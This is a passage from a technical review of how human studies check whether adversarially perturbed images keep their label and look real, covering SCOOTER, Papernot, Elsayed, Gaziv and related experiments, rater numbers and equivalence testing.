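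The third question is useful when there are too many classes to choose from, such as ImageNet's 1,000. But a photograph can have several acceptable labels. *SCOOTER*, which presents a method for studies of this kind, shows ImageNet photographs that contain both a cradle and a teddy bear, or both an alp and a ski. If a model's answer changes from "cradle" to "teddy bear", people may accept both labels, in which case the model has made no error. A tester who uses this question should therefore ask about the model's new answer as well as the original label. Including a plainly wrong label also helps catch people who accept everything.

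Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, asked people what altered pictures showed and whether they looked real. They made the pictures by altering the inputs of an image generator until a classifier mislabelled the output. Some attacks changed only fine detail, while others changed the style, which includes colours and poses. Three people labelled each of 4,800 altered pictures, and the majority answer matched the intended class for 99.2% of them. When asked whether pictures were real or fake, people called 74.3% of the detail-altered pictures and 70.8% of the style-altered ones real. They also called only 74.7% of the generator's unaltered pictures real, so most of the "fake" answers were due to the generator rather than the attack.

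An altered image can also look real when people would no longer give it its original label. Sharif and colleagues redrew digits by hand, and people confidently read the results as other digits. Participants asked whether these images looked modified would probably say no.

### An early study of the label question

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues ran an early study of whether people still give altered images their original label. Their attack turned selected pixels of a handwritten digit fully white until a network gave a chosen wrong answer. It succeeded 97% of the time and changed 4% of the pixels on average. The researchers asked 349 people recruited online whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one.

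| Images | Recognised as a digit | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Up to about 14% of pixels changed | 95% | 90% |
| More than about 14% changed | not reported | 71% |

The unaltered digits provide a baseline for the other rows. People got nearly 5% of them wrong, so the attack should not be blamed for all of the 10% of answers that were wrong in the second row. In a further test, Papernot and colleagues varied how much each selected pixel changed. People did about as well as on unaltered digits when pixels changed by up to 0.7 of the full range, and slightly worse when pixels changed by the full range.

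The study supports the claim that most digits kept their label. Papernot and colleagues also concluded from it that people cannot perceive the perturbation, but they never asked participants whether they had noticed one, and white specks on a black background are easy to see.

### Choosing images and controls

To estimate how often an attack changes the label a human would assign, the tester should draw altered images at random from the attack's output, because hand-picked examples can't give a rate. To correct a robustness score, the tester should draw from the images that the model got wrong.

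The *SCOOTER* team instead wanted to find out whether altered photographs look as real as ordinary ones, and chose their images accordingly. They began with 50,000 ImageNet photographs and removed any that showed no listed object or more than one, which left 39,394. Next, they kept up to five photographs per class, choosing those that the model under attack classified correctly with the most confidence. Finally, they inspected these by hand and replaced or cropped any with watermarks, coloured borders or filters, because people might reasonably call them modified. The final set contained 2,966 photographs.

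These photographs are unusually clear, which allows a clean comparison of real and altered images. But a label study that used only such photographs would probably underestimate how often labels change, because the labels of ambiguous photographs are likely to change more easily.

Unaltered controls should appear in the same session as the altered images, in random order. In the *SCOOTER* studies, people rated each photograph from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Real photographs averaged 1.03 when shown among the garish images from one attack, but 0.59 among the subtler images from another, although both sets of real photographs came from the same collection. People were less sure of their ratings overall when the altered images were harder to spot. Reusing the control ratings from the first study in the second would have widened the measured gap between real and altered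 images from 1.1 points to about 1.5.

It's also best not to show any participant both versions of the same image. Sharif and colleagues designed their study to prevent this, but *SCOOTER* did not, so a participant could see both by chance.

### Recruiting and screening people

People who answer online studies may be careless, may misunderstand the task or may lie about who they are. The *SCOOTER* team recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and admitted only those who had reported fluent English and normal colour vision. They then applied three checks:

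1. A colour test with five images, some of which hid a digit among coloured dots. One mistake meant exclusion.
2. A comprehension test with six pairs of photographs, in which people had to pick the modified one at least five times. The researchers made these modifications in a photo editor, not with an attack, so that nobody got practice at spotting a particular method.
3. Six attention checks hidden among the main images. Three were badly corrupted photographs that anyone should call modified, and three had written instructions on them to choose a certain answer. Two failures meant exclusion.

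In the first study, 128 people accepted the invitation and 74 produced usable ratings. Of the others, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the comprehension test, 5 failed the attention checks, and 16 left or had technical problems. Many who failed the colour test had never chosen the answer "I don't see a digit", which suggests carelessness more than colour blindness. At this rate, a tester who needs 50 usable raters would need to recruit nearly twice that number.

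Strict screening of raters is reasonable when they are asked whether an image looks modified, because careless raters make an attack look better than it is. When raters are asked to label the image, careless answers can be mistaken for changed labels, which makes the attack look worse. In both cases, the tester should not exclude people for their answers to the altered images, because those answers are what the study measures.

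### Turning several answers into one label

Raters disagree, so the tester needs a rule for when an image has a label, such as the 70% agreement that Tramèr and colleagues required. The choice of rule probably explains why the two versions of their study reported different shares of changed labels.

A simple majority is an especially weak standard when there are only two possible answers. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) had five people label each generated image. The classifier for faces sorted them into male and female, and all five people agreed on only about 55% of the faces. With five raters and two answers, one answer always has a majority, so a majority rule labels even a face on which people split three to two. A 70% rule would require four of the five to agree.

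Images that fail the rule belong in a separate category, because if people split between "dog" and "wolf", the tester has no good reason to say that the label changed or stayed the same. *Defuse* (2021) reports that people agreed slightly less about generated images from regions where the model made mistakes than about other generated images. The images that lower a robustness score may therefore also be the ones with the least certain labels. A study can record this uncertainty by asking participants for their confidence along with the label, as the interface in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) does.

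### How many images and how many raters

Suppose people label n randomly chosen altered images and not one has changed its label. If the true share of changed labels were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest share that is still plausible, with 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the human label changes for none of 100 altered images, the true share of changed labels could still be about 3%. If a few labels have changed, the tester needs more images to support the same claim.

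| Labels found to have changed | Images needed to show that fewer than 5% change | Fewer than 2% | Fewer than 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 149 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 236 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 313 | 628 |

The tester should fix the number of images in advance. Adding images until the result looks good makes the 95% figure too optimistic.

The formula doesn't include the number of raters, so even a thousand people labeling the same 59 images can't establish that fewer than 1% of labels change. Extra raters do make each image's label more reliable, which matters because a mistaken label can look like a changed one.

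Suppose each rater is wrong 5% of the time, about the error rate that Papernot and colleagues found for unaltered digits, and that raters err independently. The chance that most raters get an image wrong is then

- 0.7% with three raters,
- 0.1% with five, and
- 0.02% with seven.

In a study of 299 images whose labels had all survived, three raters per image would still wrongly report about two changed labels on average. With five raters, about 30% of such studies would contain at least one such error, and with seven, about 6% would. Five raters per image is therefore a sensible minimum for showing that fewer than 1% of labels change. This requires about 1,500 answers, or 30 people labeling 50 altered images each. If each person also labels 50 unaltered images, the main task takes under 12 minutes at about seven seconds per image, the pace of the *SCOOTER* raters.

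Raters don't err independently, because they tend to mislabel the same ambiguous images. Adding more raters won't remove these shared errors. The unaltered control images help, since they show how often the procedure assigns them a wrong label.

The same calculation helps interpret the 99.2% match rate that Poursaeed and colleagues reported. They used three raters per picture, so ordinary mistakes could account for most of the 0.8% that didn't match. Labels for unattacked pictures would have shown whether they did, but the paper reported none. Even if every mismatch were a changed label, though, with 4,800 pictures the true rate of changed labels would probably be no higher than about 1%.

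### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean that images look alike

The analysis is different if the claim is that altered images look as real as unaltered ones. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes it as a common error to conclude that people can't tell two groups apart because the difference between their average ratings is not statistically significant.

Suppose a small pilot finds that real photographs score 0.5 higher than altered ones on a scale from −2 to +2, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 1.3. The difference isn't significant, because the interval includes zero. But the interval also includes 1.3, which would mean that people usually spot the altered images. The pilot was too small to tell which is true. If a nonsignificant difference counted as proof that an attack is invisible, researchers could get that proof more easily by asking fewer people.

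An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the attack. The researcher first chooses a margin, meaning the largest difference that is too small to matter. Two one-sided tests then ask whether the data rule out a difference above the margin in either direction. If D is the average rating of real images minus that of altered ones, and the margin is 0.2, the data must reject both of these hypotheses:

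$$D \le -0.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad D \ge 0.2$$

At the usual 5% level, this means the whole 90% confidence interval for D must lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The pilot would correctly fail. A larger study could find a statistically significant difference of 0.05, and the attack would still pass because that difference is well within the margin.

Choosing the margin is the hard part. *Making 'null effects' informative* recommends the smallest difference that people would care about. For back pain on a 100-millimetre scale, one such margin is 9 millimetres, the change at which patients start to say they feel slightly better. The *SCOOTER* team instead arrived at 0.2 by repeatedly drawing groups of 50 raters from their first three studies. Across these groups, the average rating of real photographs varied by up to about 0.2 around its usual value. This shows how much ratings vary with the choice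 of raters, but not how large a difference would make a viewer suspicious. A tester with a particular viewer in mind would need a margin based on that viewer.

### SCOOTER's definition and results

Using R for a person's rating of how real an image looks, *SCOOTER* defines an unrestricted adversarial example by three conditions:

$$O(x') = O(x), \qquad f(x') \neq O(x'), \qquad \left|\,\mathbb{E}[R(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R(x)]\,\right| \le \Delta$$

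The first two requirements make up criterion C, under which the model answers wrongly but the image keeps its label. The third is that altered images look about as real, on average, as images from the original collection, within a tolerance Δ. An altered ImageNet picture may therefore be as blurry and badly lit as ImageNet pictures often are. The definition also assumes that the original has exactly one correct label and that the model gets it right, and it sets no pixel-norm limit on the change.

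The researchers tested six attacks on a network adversarially trained at the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255. Three change colours. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image, cAdv recolours parts of it with a colourisation network, and NCF (Natural Color Fool) recolours regions using colours typical of such scenes. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models, a common type of image generator.

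The study had 346 participants, with 50 to 74 for each attack. Each participant rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs, drawn at random. Ratings by the same person or of the same image tend to be similar, so treating all 34,600 ratings as independent would overstate the precision. The researchers used a statistical model that accounts for this, then ran the equivalence test with a margin of 0.2.

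| Attack | Share of photographs that fooled the model | Average rating, real | Average rating, altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |

All six attacks failed by a wide margin. Even for AdvPP, the most convincing, the difference was more than five times the 0.2 allowed, so a somewhat larger allowance wouldn't have changed the result. NCF fooled the model most often but was the least convincing to people. A seventh attack, designed to transfer between models, was about as convincing to people as AdvPP but fooled the model on less than 4% of photographs.

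Failing an equivalence test shows only that the data don't establish equivalence. Concluding from that alone that the images look different reverses the mistake of treating a non-significant difference as proof of no difference. Here, though, the differences are far outside the equivalence margin, so the data do show that the images look different.

The test was demanding. Participants knew that some photographs were modified, had just practised finding modifications, and could earn a place on a leaderboard. Someone scrolling past the same pictures might notice much less. The target model was also harder to fool than the undefended networks that many such attacks were designed for, and the researchers suspect that this forced larger changes. The results are strong evidence against claims that the attacks are imperceptible, but weaker evidence about whether an unsuspecting viewer would notice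 them.

The test compares average ratings, so an attack could pass even if a few of its images were obvious fakes. If 5% of its images were rated −2 and the rest were rated 0.9, the same as real photographs, its average would be only about 0.15 lower than that of real photographs. With enough raters, the attack would pass.

### Replacing the raters with a measure or a model

A *SCOOTER* study costs about £215 per attack, so researchers have a reason to use something cheaper. *SCOOTER* combined the attack rankings from eight automatic measures of image quality. The NCF attack ranked first, although people found it the least convincing. ACA and AdvPP ranked last.

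Part of this mismatch may come from the number of images. One of the measures, the Fréchet distance, compares two sets of images by the statistics of their features in a neural network, and it tends to be larger when a set is small. NCF produced more than 2,700 successful images and had the smallest distance, while AdvPP produced about 240 and had the largest. The ranking by this distance may therefore reflect each attack's success rate as well as its image quality.

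Measures that compare each altered image with its original avoid this problem, but they didn't do well either. The team tried 15, including SSIM and LPIPS, and none tracked human ratings reliably for all six attacks. The most consistent was TOPIQ, a learned measure of image quality. Its rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.46 for SemanticAdv and 0.27 for DiffAttack, but below 0.15 for the other four attacks, including a slightly negative value for cAdv.

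The team also gave each photograph to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, with roughly the same instructions and rating scale. Rating all 2,966 altered photographs from one attack would have cost about five dollars.

| Photographs | GPT-4o's average rating | Share rated on the correct side of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 1.81 | 96% |
| SemanticAdv | −0.91 | 89% |
| cAdv | −1.41 | 90% |
| NCF | −1.50 | 95% |
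| DiffAttack | −1.51 | 89% |
| AdvPP | 0.50 | 29% |
| ACA | −0.63 | 61% |

GPT-4o caught the obvious attacks but missed most of AdvPP's images, which people also found hardest to spot. Its failure to flag an image is therefore not useful evidence that the image is unaltered. But it rarely called a real photograph modified, so a flag is useful evidence of alteration, and a tester could use it to reject a poor attack before paying participants.

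GPT-4o's average ratings are more informative than its individual verdicts. It rated AdvPP's images as probably real, but still 1.3 points below real photographs, a larger gap than the 1.1 points in people's ratings. A tester who compared its ratings of altered images with its ratings of unaltered controls would have reached the same conclusion as the human study for all six attacks.

GPT-4o is an old model by now, and newer ones may do better. Before relying on any model as a rater, a tester should compare it with people on a sample of images from the attack in question, because GPT-4o's performance varied so much between attacks. If the rater's task is to label the images, the same change may fool both the rater and the model under test. The two will then agree on a wrong answer, and the image's true label will appear to have changed.

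### When people notice the change but keep the label

The *SCOOTER* raters judged whether photographs were modified. Nobody asked them what the photographs showed, in either the main studies or those in the appendices. The definition requires the label to stay the same, but the experiments test only whether the images look unmodified and whether the model gets them wrong. Failing the appearance test is therefore no evidence that any label changed.

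The closest thing to a label check is the accuracy of four other networks on the altered photographs, measured against the original labels. On NCF's images, three of the four still gave the original label 85% to 92% of the time, which is modest evidence that the objects remained recognizable. On ACA's images, all four gave it only 27% to 36% of the time. The researchers say ACA in effect produces new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. Either ACA fools many networks at once or it often removes the object, and the only way to find out is to ask people what they see.

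Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether people could still classify photographs after an obvious change. They laid a pattern of coloured polygons over photographs from ten very different ImageNet classes, at three levels of opacity. Six people chose one of the ten classes for 25 photographs at each level, with no time limit.

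| Opacity of the pattern (out of 255) | 0 | 64 | 96 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 26% |
| ResNet-50 trained on similar patterns | 100% | 99% | 97% | 87% |

These images would surely fail an equivalence test of whether they look modified, but people nearly always gave them the original label. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that the images are valid adversarial examples even at the highest opacity. This is very likely true of most of them. The gap between people and the standard network is far too large to be explained by changed labels.

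The study can't show that the rate of changed labels is low, though. At 93% accuracy, 10 of 150 answers were wrong. If all six people saw the same 25 photographs, the errors could be scattered, leaving every photograph with its majority label, or they could fall mostly on two photographs that had become unreadable. The true share of photographs that lose their label could be as high as 11% in the first case and 23% in the second. A list of ten very different classes also makes guessing easier, and unlimited time gives people the best chance to work out what is behind the pattern.

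### Reporting the study

To let readers judge a human study, its report should give the exact question and answer options, the viewing time, and how the tester chose the images. It should also give the number of images, the number of raters per image and the agreement rule, and list the images people didn't agree on. It should show results for altered images next to those for the controls, each with a confidence interval. If the claim is about appearance, the report should state the margin and the reason for it.

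A report of the study should also describe the raters. In the *SCOOTER* studies, the median age was 29, and South Africans were overrepresented. Age and nationality probably have little effect on whether raters think a photograph looks modified, but they could affect how raters name an unfamiliar dog breed or kitchen tool.

A study should also report clearly how many people were excluded at each stage. *SCOOTER* lists 85 people invited to the DiffAttack study, but 50 who finished and 56 who failed a check or dropped out, a total of 106. Some people may be counted under more than one heading, but a reader can't tell. The team published the images and all the individual ratings, so anyone can repeat the equivalence test with a different margin, or show the images to new raters and ask what they see.

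## How viewing conditions and perturbations change the label people give

The label people give an image depends on how long they look at it, which question they are asked and which answers they can choose from. The oracle O(x) depends only on the image, so it leaves out these factors.

Viewing conditions can change the label people give even to an unaltered image. Kul and Wills (2026), in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, used photographs of everyday objects that eight volunteers had all named correctly. When a new group could look for as long as they liked and type any one-word name, 94% of their answers were right. A second group saw each photograph for 50 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that cuts visual processing short, and 71% of their answers were right. They often mistook helmets for balls, mugs, bowls or plates. In a later experiment,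 people also saw the photographs for 50 milliseconds but picked from a list of nine names, and 86% of their answers were right. The two 50-millisecond groups differed (25 people in a laboratory, then 398 online), so the 15-point gap is only a rough measure of how much the list helped.

If a tester flashed altered photographs for 50 milliseconds and compared people's answers with the recorded labels, many answers would differ for reasons other than the attack.

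### Perturbations that mislead people at a glance

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) deliberately showed people images only briefly. People with plenty of time rarely mistake a cat for a dog, so a perturbation's weak effect would hardly show up in their answers. Hurried people make some mistakes even without a perturbation, so a small rise in their error rate can be measured.

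An attacker normally needs access to a model's internals to compute a perturbation, and nobody has that access to a brain. But a perturbation that fools several networks often fools others too, so Elsayed and colleagues built each one to fool ten networks at once. They gave each network an extra first layer that blurs the edges of the picture, as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. Each perturbation pushed a picture towards the other class in a pair, such as from cat to dog, spider to snake or broccoli to cabbage. They set the L∞ size of the perturbations at 32/255, eight times the usual ImageNet limit, knowing that people could see the change.

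The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then a series of high-contrast masks, and pressed one of two buttons. Any strong noise makes a picture harder to read, so more errors on altered pictures would prove little by themselves. The researchers therefore added a control condition with each perturbation flipped upside down before it was added to the picture. The flipped perturbation has the same size and texture but no longer lines up with the picture. It changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the unflipped attacks succeeded against those networks 57% to 89% of the time.

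People made more errors with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, describe what appears to be the same experiment, with the same numbers of participants, and report that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points. The effect was clear for pets and vegetables but borderline for spiders and snakes.

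Elsayed and colleagues also ran a test in which both available answers were wrong. For example, a participant might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". In all three groups of pictures, participants chose the attack's target class more than half the time, whereas they should have chosen each answer equally often if the perturbation merely hid detail.

This attack may have fooled people, or it may have changed what the picture shows, for example from a cat to a dog. Elsayed and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it differs from the human label of the clean picture. They argue that someone with unlimited time still sees the original object, and invite readers to check this on the printed examples. In effect, judgments made without time pressure determine which quick answers are errors. Some such division is necessary, because if the same answers served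 as both the test and the standard for correctness, people could never be wrong. The researchers admit that fooling people who have unlimited time will require a better source of truth than human labels.

More time does not remove the effect completely. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with about 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 8.9% with flipped perturbations and 13.5% with upright ones. They accept that the upright perturbations may cause some of this difference by covering the parts of the picture that distinguish a cat from a dog.

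### A slight bias and a changed majority label

As in the study by Zimmerli and colleagues, the average error rate doesn't show how many pictures have a new majority label. If the 13.5% error rate were the same for every picture, the majority of five independent raters would be wrong about roughly 2% of the pictures. If just over half of viewers were wrong about some pictures and nobody was wrong about the rest, nearly 27% of the pictures could have a wrong majority label.

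The main experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues show that even a small bias can be real. They used perturbations with L∞ sizes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255, and set no time limit. Each person saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and picked the one that looked more like a given class. Both copies showed the same object, so the object itself couldn't guide the choice.

In one of these experiments, with 389 people, neither copy of the photograph showed the class people were asked about. The researchers might perturb one copy of an omelette photograph towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", then ask in separate blocks which copy looked more like a cat and which looked more like a truck. People chose the copy perturbed towards the named class 55% to 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Even at a perturbation size of 2, they chose it 52% of the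 time. At that size, a network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

People answered differently about the same pair of pictures depending on the question, so they weren't simply picking the noisier copy. This is good evidence that people can use information in tiny perturbations. But it is very little evidence against the standard test, because both copies still show an omelette. When people classified single pictures altered by as much as 16/255, they made relatively few errors.

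The type of network used to make the perturbation also mattered. In another experiment, people compared perturbations aimed at the same class. They preferred those made with a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts of an image directly, to those made with a convolutional network, which builds up from small neighbourhoods. The self-attention perturbations worked partly by altering edges, which people could apparently pick up.

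### Perturbations that replace the label

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, produced a much larger effect by attacking an adversarially trained network. They started from photographs of animals in nine categories, such as dog, frog and crab, and allowed an L2 change of up to 30. The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no mask, then chose one of the nine categories.

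| How the researchers made the change | Effect on people at an L2 size of 30 |
|---|---|
| Attack on an ordinary network | Almost none |
| Attack on a robust network, away from the original category | About 90% of answers no longer named the original category |
| Attack on a robust network, towards a chosen category | 60% of answers named the chosen category (chance is 11%) |
| Blending in a photograph of the chosen category | Almost none |

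The figures for people allow for careless answers, which the researchers estimated from trials with a plain circle or triangle. Haste is unlikely to explain the effect, because results were much the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, although nobody had unlimited time.

Here the majority label did change. If people named the original category in only 10% of their answers, at least 80% of the pictures must have lost their old majority label. Had more than 20% kept it, the original category would have made up more than 10% of the answers.

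The 60% figure is harder to interpret. If 60% of people chose the target category for every picture, each picture would have a new majority label, but none would meet the 70% rule that Tramèr and colleagues used. If everyone chose the target category for a fifth of the pictures and exactly half did for the rest, only that fifth would have a new majority label. The true share of pictures with a new majority label probably lies between these extremes, but the study required answers from only two people per picture, too few to settle any one picture's label.

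Gaziv and colleagues call these changes small because random noise of the same size doesn't change people's answers, and because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in L2 distance. But an L2 size of 30 is large by the standards of robustness testing. It is equivalent to changing every value in the picture by about 20/255, which is five times the usual limit of 4/255. The study therefore doesn't show that the usual limit is too loose.

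The experiment shows that a tester who checks labels on one network's adversarial examples can't assume the result holds for another's. At the same L2 size, attacks on a robust network changed the label people gave, while attacks on an ordinary network did not. Addepalli and colleagues had reported the same pattern after looking at example pictures, and this experiment confirms it with a panel of viewers.

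### Guessing what a machine would answer

The label people choose can depend on the question they are asked as well as the image. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine sometimes labels pictures in surprising ways, and asked them to guess its labels. In the first experiment, the pictures were 48 artificial patterns that a network confidently classified as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. People saw each pattern with two labels, the machine's and a random one from the other 47, and picked the machine's 74% of the time. They tended to prefer the random label for only 3 of the 48 patterns.

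People who correctly guess the machine's label may not see the object it names. Someone who picks "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a round golden blob may only be reasoning that bagels are round and golden.

Zhou and Firestone anticipated this objection. In one experiment, the instructions left out the machine and asked only "What is this?", with all 48 labels on offer, and people still agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Zhou and Firestone concede that most participants probably did not truly recognise the objects. They reply that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is a dog, and that a network's output cannot show this difference because it is always the best label available. This is a fair point about comparing people with networks, but for someone who needs a human label, it means that an answer from a closed list may record only a resemblance.

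Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and found much weaker agreement between people and the machine than the headline figures suggest. Zhou and Firestone had reported that about 90% of people agreed with the machine at above-chance rates when choosing from 48 labels. But a person had to match the machine on only two of the 48 patterns to count, and Dujmović and colleagues calculate that blindfolded participants would have scored about 45% on this measure. On average, people matched the machine on 10% of the patterns, where chance is 2%, and nobody matched it on as many as half.

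They then used ten of the patterns to test the effect of the answer list directly. One was a glowing orange curve that the network classified as a volcano.

| Other labels on offer | Share of answers that matched the machine | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Three random ones | 49.8% | 25% |
| Three that share a visible feature (for the volcano: lighter, missile, table lamp) | 28.5% | 25% |

The patterns were the same in both cases, so the agreement depended heavily on the alternatives being implausible. A few patterns did depict their class, including one that plainly looked like a chain-link fence. For most of the others, "no class" would have better described what people saw, but neither study offered that answer in these experiments.

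The effect of the question is even clearer with handwritten digits. In the study by Papernot and colleagues, people gave most of the altered digits their original labels. Zhou and Firestone took 100 digits altered by the same attack and asked people which digit the machine had identified, but did not allow the original digit as an answer. People named the machine's digit 16% of the time, slightly above the 11% expected by chance, according to the reanalysis. Only the first study measured the human label, because in the second, people gave their next-best guess after Zhou and Firestone had ruled that label out.

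### Pictures with more than one right answer

A model that changes its answer may simply be naming something else in the picture. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, attacked a network on photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. They showed each altered photograph to five people, together with the network's new answer, and asked whether that class was relevant to the image. At least four of the five said yes for 22.01% of the network's answers. (The paper's totals imply that this is a share of the photographs that the attack turned from right to wrong.)

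In one example, an attack changed the network's answer from "jeep" to "ambulance" for a vehicle that already had a red cross on it. The attack shifted the network's attention to the cross, so the picture's content and possible labels stayed the same, and only the network's choice of label changed. To confirm this in other cases, a tester would also have to ask people whether the new label fits the unaltered photograph.

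When Stock and Cisse showed people only the regions that had most influenced the network's answer, the share of answers people accepted rose to 30.80%. Some of these regions revealed an object that people had overlooked in the full picture. Others had lost so much context that a wrong label became plausible. Cropping a picture can therefore change the label people give it, even if the remaining pixels are unchanged.

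People are also more likely to accept a proposed label than to choose it themselves. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, point out that ImageNet's annotators saw one proposed label at a time and only decided whether the picture contained that object, without having to classify the picture. Tsipras and colleagues gave new annotators a short list of candidate labels for each of 10,000 photographs, and asked them to label every object and pick the main one. They found that 2,156 photographs contained objects from at least two classes. In 650 of these, most annotators chose a main object other than the one in the recorded label. For example, a photograph recorded as "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, might mostly show a military uniform.

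Suppose a photograph is labelled "pickelhaube" but the helmet is not its main object. The label is correct if people are asked whether the photograph contains a pickelhaube, but wrong if they are asked to name the main object. If a tester asks the second question about an altered copy, the alteration will seem to have changed the label, even though the original photograph would have given the same result.

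Even a single object can have several correct labels. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes a new labelling of ImageNet. Under its annotation guide, annotators should record every label that applies and expect objects made of materials such as wool and velvet to have more than one.

### When people disagree with one another

In all these cases, the majority label can hide people who consistently see something else. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, tried to make digits that people would label differently. They used an image generator to produce digits to which a network gave equal probability of being, say, a 3 or a 7, or that two networks classified differently. After exclusions, 246 people had labelled 19,943 of these images, and their answers varied for more than half of them.

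With only about six answers per image, one unusual answer is enough to produce variation. The researchers counted an image as a success in dividing people if the two intended digits together received at least 80% of the answers and each received at least 10%. A five-to-one split meets this standard, but it would also meet a 70% rule for a clear majority label. So these images are less ambiguous than the term "success" suggests.

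In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues adjusted a network to each of 18 people, using about 500 of that person's answers. They then made digits intended to look like one number to one person and a different number to another. When the two people split between those numbers, they split in the predicted direction about 12% more often than with the earlier images. The effect is modest, but it shows that some of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people. Using more raters would measure these differences more accurately but would not remove them.

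Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether a robust network could stand in for people, as the success of Gaziv's attacks on such networks might suggest. They used four robust ImageNet networks and adapted the method of Golan and colleagues, using an image generator to make pictures on which two networks confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with no time limit, and ten people judged each of the 1,008 pictures.

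The majority of the other nine viewers predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. The four networks predicted it between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which the researchers describe as chance level. Their average of 50% follows from the design, because whenever two networks give opposite answers and a person has to pick one, exactly one network is right. But the design didn't guarantee that all four would score about equally, since any one of them could have matched people much better than the others.

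Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. On average, these networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often than the rest. A robust network is therefore useful for finding pictures whose label may have changed, but not for deciding whether it has.

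The high agreement among people also depends on their having only two labels to choose from. Reznik and colleagues say that some of the shapes were ambiguous or hard to describe. People may agree that a shape looks more like a lion than a race car, yet not call it a lion when they can answer freely. The researchers also asked how confident people were in each choice ("certain", "hesitating" or "guessing"), which helps identify such cases but doesn't replace a "neither" option.

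### Defining a human label under stated conditions

A tester can make the oracle precise by writing the conditions into it. Suppose people from a given group see an image x for a time t, then answer a question q by choosing from a set of answers A. Let p(a | x) be the share of that group who would choose answer a, and let τ be the share required for agreement. Then

$$O_{t,q,A}(x) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } p_{t,q,A}(a \mid x) \ge \tau \\ \text{no agreed label} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

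If τ is more than one half, at most one answer can qualify. "No class" is an answer that people can agree on if A includes it, so it differs from "no agreed label".

If a picture can have several right answers, the tester needs a set of labels rather than a single one. Let S(x) contain every label that at least a share τ of people accept for picture x. A model's answer for the attacked picture x' is then wrong only if it lies outside S(x'). Stock and Cisse in effect used τ = 0.8. The jeep with the red cross could have both "jeep" and "ambulance" in its set before and after the attack, and neither answer would be an error.

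For either definition, a study has to state the group of viewers, the viewing time, the question, the answer options and the agreement rule, as any report of a human study should. The experiments above add four more conditions:

- what the viewers know about the images and any attack;
- whether a mask follows each image, and how long viewers have to answer;
- whether they see the whole image, and whether they see it alone or beside another version;
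- whether an image can have more than one label.

Two recent studies of object recognition collected labels from people in different ways. *LAION-C* (2025) gave people 2.5 seconds to view each distorted image and 2 more seconds to choose one of 16 classes. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) also offered 16 labels, but added a "not clear" option and asked for first impressions. Participants who couldn't recognize an image would have had to guess in the first study but could answer "not clear" in the second.

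The right viewing conditions depend on what the tester wants to establish. To show that a model has misread a photograph, the tester should normally ask people to label it without a time limit. To find out whether a sticker on a road sign would mislead drivers, the tester needs to show people the sign only briefly, because drivers at speed may misread a sign that they would read correctly in a photograph.

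## Correcting robustness scores and training when labels have changed

If an attack alters an image of a horse so that people call it a dog, scoring that image with "horse" as the right answer is a mistake. A tester who knows which labels changed can correct the score. Correcting training is harder for a developer, because training produces millions of altered images that nobody will look at.

### Checking one model's failures

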